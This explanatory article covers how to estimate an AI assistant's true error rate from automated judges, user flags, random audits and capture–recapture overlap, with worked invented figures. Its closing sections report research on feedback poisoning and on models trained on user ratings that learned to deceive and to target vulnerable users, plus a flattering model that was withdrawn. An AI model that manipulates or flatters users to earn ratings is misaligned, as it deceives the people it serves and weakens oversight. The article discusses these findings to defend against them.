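*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, to models that grade answers. It adds an interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f, which people have to estimate by labelling a sample. If the software company labelled 200 faulty and 200 sound answers, the interval would run from about 2% to 13%, much wider than the random audit's.

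Most of that width comes from uncertainty in f, because f applies to the 92% of answers that are sound. If the checker flags 12% of sound answers instead of 10%, the same raw count implies an error rate of only 5.3%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample and then choosing the mix of faulty and sound answers that gives the narrowest interval. Here that mix is about nine sound answers for each faulty one, but the interval is still wider than the audit's.

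The correction's advantage is that the company can reuse s and f every month, provided they stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can fail badly when the answering model changes. The paper measures a checker's quality as J, the denominator s − f, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one checker had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, too low to distinguish from guessing. Using the same s and f for both models on such questions could make the more accurate model look clearly worse.

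The same could happen to the software company after a model update. Suppose the error rate stays at 8%, but the new model's errors are subtler and the checker catches only 60% of them. The checker now flags 14% of answers. With the old calibration, the company would estimate an error rate of 5.7% and report an improvement, even though the true rate hasn't changed. It needs to label a fresh sample after each model change.

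No correction works if the checker flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations from the coffee brand's assistant, the automatic gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With p = 0, the formula can only return zero or a negative number. In a batch of 220 conversations, the model behind the gate had recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and did not receive these notes. A company can find such a fault by testing the gate on a few answers already known to be wrong.

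### Comparing what users and the checker find

A third estimate uses the overlap between two lists of confirmed errors. Users found 240 and the checker found 6,400, and suppose 192 answers are on both lists. The checker thus caught 192 of the 240 errors that users reported, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all errors, its 6,400 finds are 80% of the total, which is therefore 8,000:

N = 240 × 6,400 / 192 = 8,000

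This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals, and *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies it to two sets of records. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same work, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes.

The French study lists four conditions. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, the records must match correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a list, and the population must not change. The software company can match answers by their log number and draw both lists from the same month. It can't assume that users and the checker find errors independently, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

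| Errors on both lists | Share of user-reported errors that the checker caught | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 12,800 |
| 192 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 228 | 95% | About 6,700 |

An overlap of 120 would mean that users tend to report errors that the checker misses, such as a price copied from the wrong plan's page. The checker would then catch a smaller share of reported errors than of all errors, so the estimate would be too high.

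An overlap of 228 would mean that users and the checker tend to find the same conspicuous errors, such as a strange number or an invented product name. The checker would then catch a larger share of the reported errors than of the unreported ones, and the estimate would be too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same two biases in disease records and recommends using at least three sources.

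*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that neither independence nor an equal chance of detection can be tested directly. The random audit offers an indirect check. If the checker caught 26 of the audit's 32 faulty answers (81%) but only 120 of the 240 that users reported (50%), the company would know that the lists depend on each other and that 12,800 is too high.

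Both lists must contain only confirmed errors, because false alarms lengthen the lists but rarely appear on both, which inflates the estimate. If their false alarms were independent, users and the checker would both flag 238 answers. With that overlap, all 700 user flags and all 15,600 checker flags, the formula gives about 45,900 faulty answers. Confirming a sample of the checker's flags is enough, so nobody has to read all 15,600 answers. If 164 of 400 sampled answers are faulty, about 6,400 of the 15,600 are.

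The random audit is the safest of the three because it doesn't depend on a stable checker or independent lists. The overlap is most useful for showing which kinds of error the checker misses.

### When flags suddenly rise

Suppose the number of flags rises from 700 one month to 900 the next, with 100,000 answers each month. If users flag answers independently, chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 50 from its usual level. But at least three different changes could each explain the rise.

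| | Faulty answers | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 8,000 | 240 | 460 | 34% |
| The error rate doubles | 16,000 | 480 | 420 | 53% |
| Users flag more sound answers | 8,000 | 240 | 660 | 27% |
| Users report more of the errors they receive | 8,000 | 440 | 460 | 49% |

Doubling the error rate raises the number of flags by only 29%, because most flags were already false. Checking the flags would reveal whether users had merely complained more about sound answers, but it could not reliably distinguish more errors from more reporting, since the share of correct flags is similar in both cases. A new audit of 400 answers could distinguish them, because about 64 would be faulty if the error rate had doubled and about 32 if it hadn't. A larger feedback button like Zapier's could increase reports fourfold without any change in the answers.

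Pinterest's experience supports treating the two measures separately. Dobi and colleagues report that the share of views going to violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Pinterest also checks sudden rises in its own sampled estimate, because when violations are rare, a few false alarms by the labelling model can look like a real increase. It has the model relabel the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts.

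A rise in complaints can still reveal problems that a company's tests miss. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) that early reports of worse answers from Claude were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. As reports became more frequent and persistent, the company investigated and found three infrastructure bugs. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations had failed to capture the problem. According to a summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes.

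The model may not have changed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in its coding product and related tools. The service that other developers use was unaffected. The software company should therefore log every change to the prompt, the retriever and the chat window next to its daily count of flags.

### Privacy and dishonest reports

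Detailed logs contain customers' questions, which may include names, contracts or health problems. In its postmortem, Anthropic reports that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, and that this made the bugs harder to reproduce. Such controls would also restrict a random audit, which has to include conversations that users haven't reported.

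The software company can reduce the conflict by telling customers about the audit, removing names and account numbers before review, and limiting who can open the logs. Pinterest restricts access to its samples and keeps them for a limited time. But if the company deletes logs after 30 days, it can't check a complaint from a customer who discovers two months later that the plan has no email support. As a compromise, it could let customers save the conversation themselves. For tests, the company can keep the passages and rewrite the question without personal details.

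Some reports will be dishonest. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's ratings can plant false claims in a model that learns from feedback. Checking each report against the logged passages protects against this, as long as no report can change a help page or a model without review. All reports about the same answer should count as one case, or a determined group could decide what the company fixes first.

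### Why ratings should not be a training reward

Skipping the review and training the model to earn good ratings would be simpler, but the ratings would be a weak signal of whether an answer is sound. With the invented figures, if every answer without a flag earned one point, sound answers would average 0.995 points and faulty ones 0.97. If customers like hearing that they have email support, even slightly better ratings for answers that say so could outweigh this difference of 0.025.

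Williams and Carroll (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this. Real users may react differently, but OpenAI also believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably contributed to the flattery in a model it had to withdraw in April 2025.

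Confirmed cases are safer to train on than raw user feedback. The company can reward the model for giving the plan's limits and penalise it for promising email support, even if the customer gave that promise a thumbs-up.
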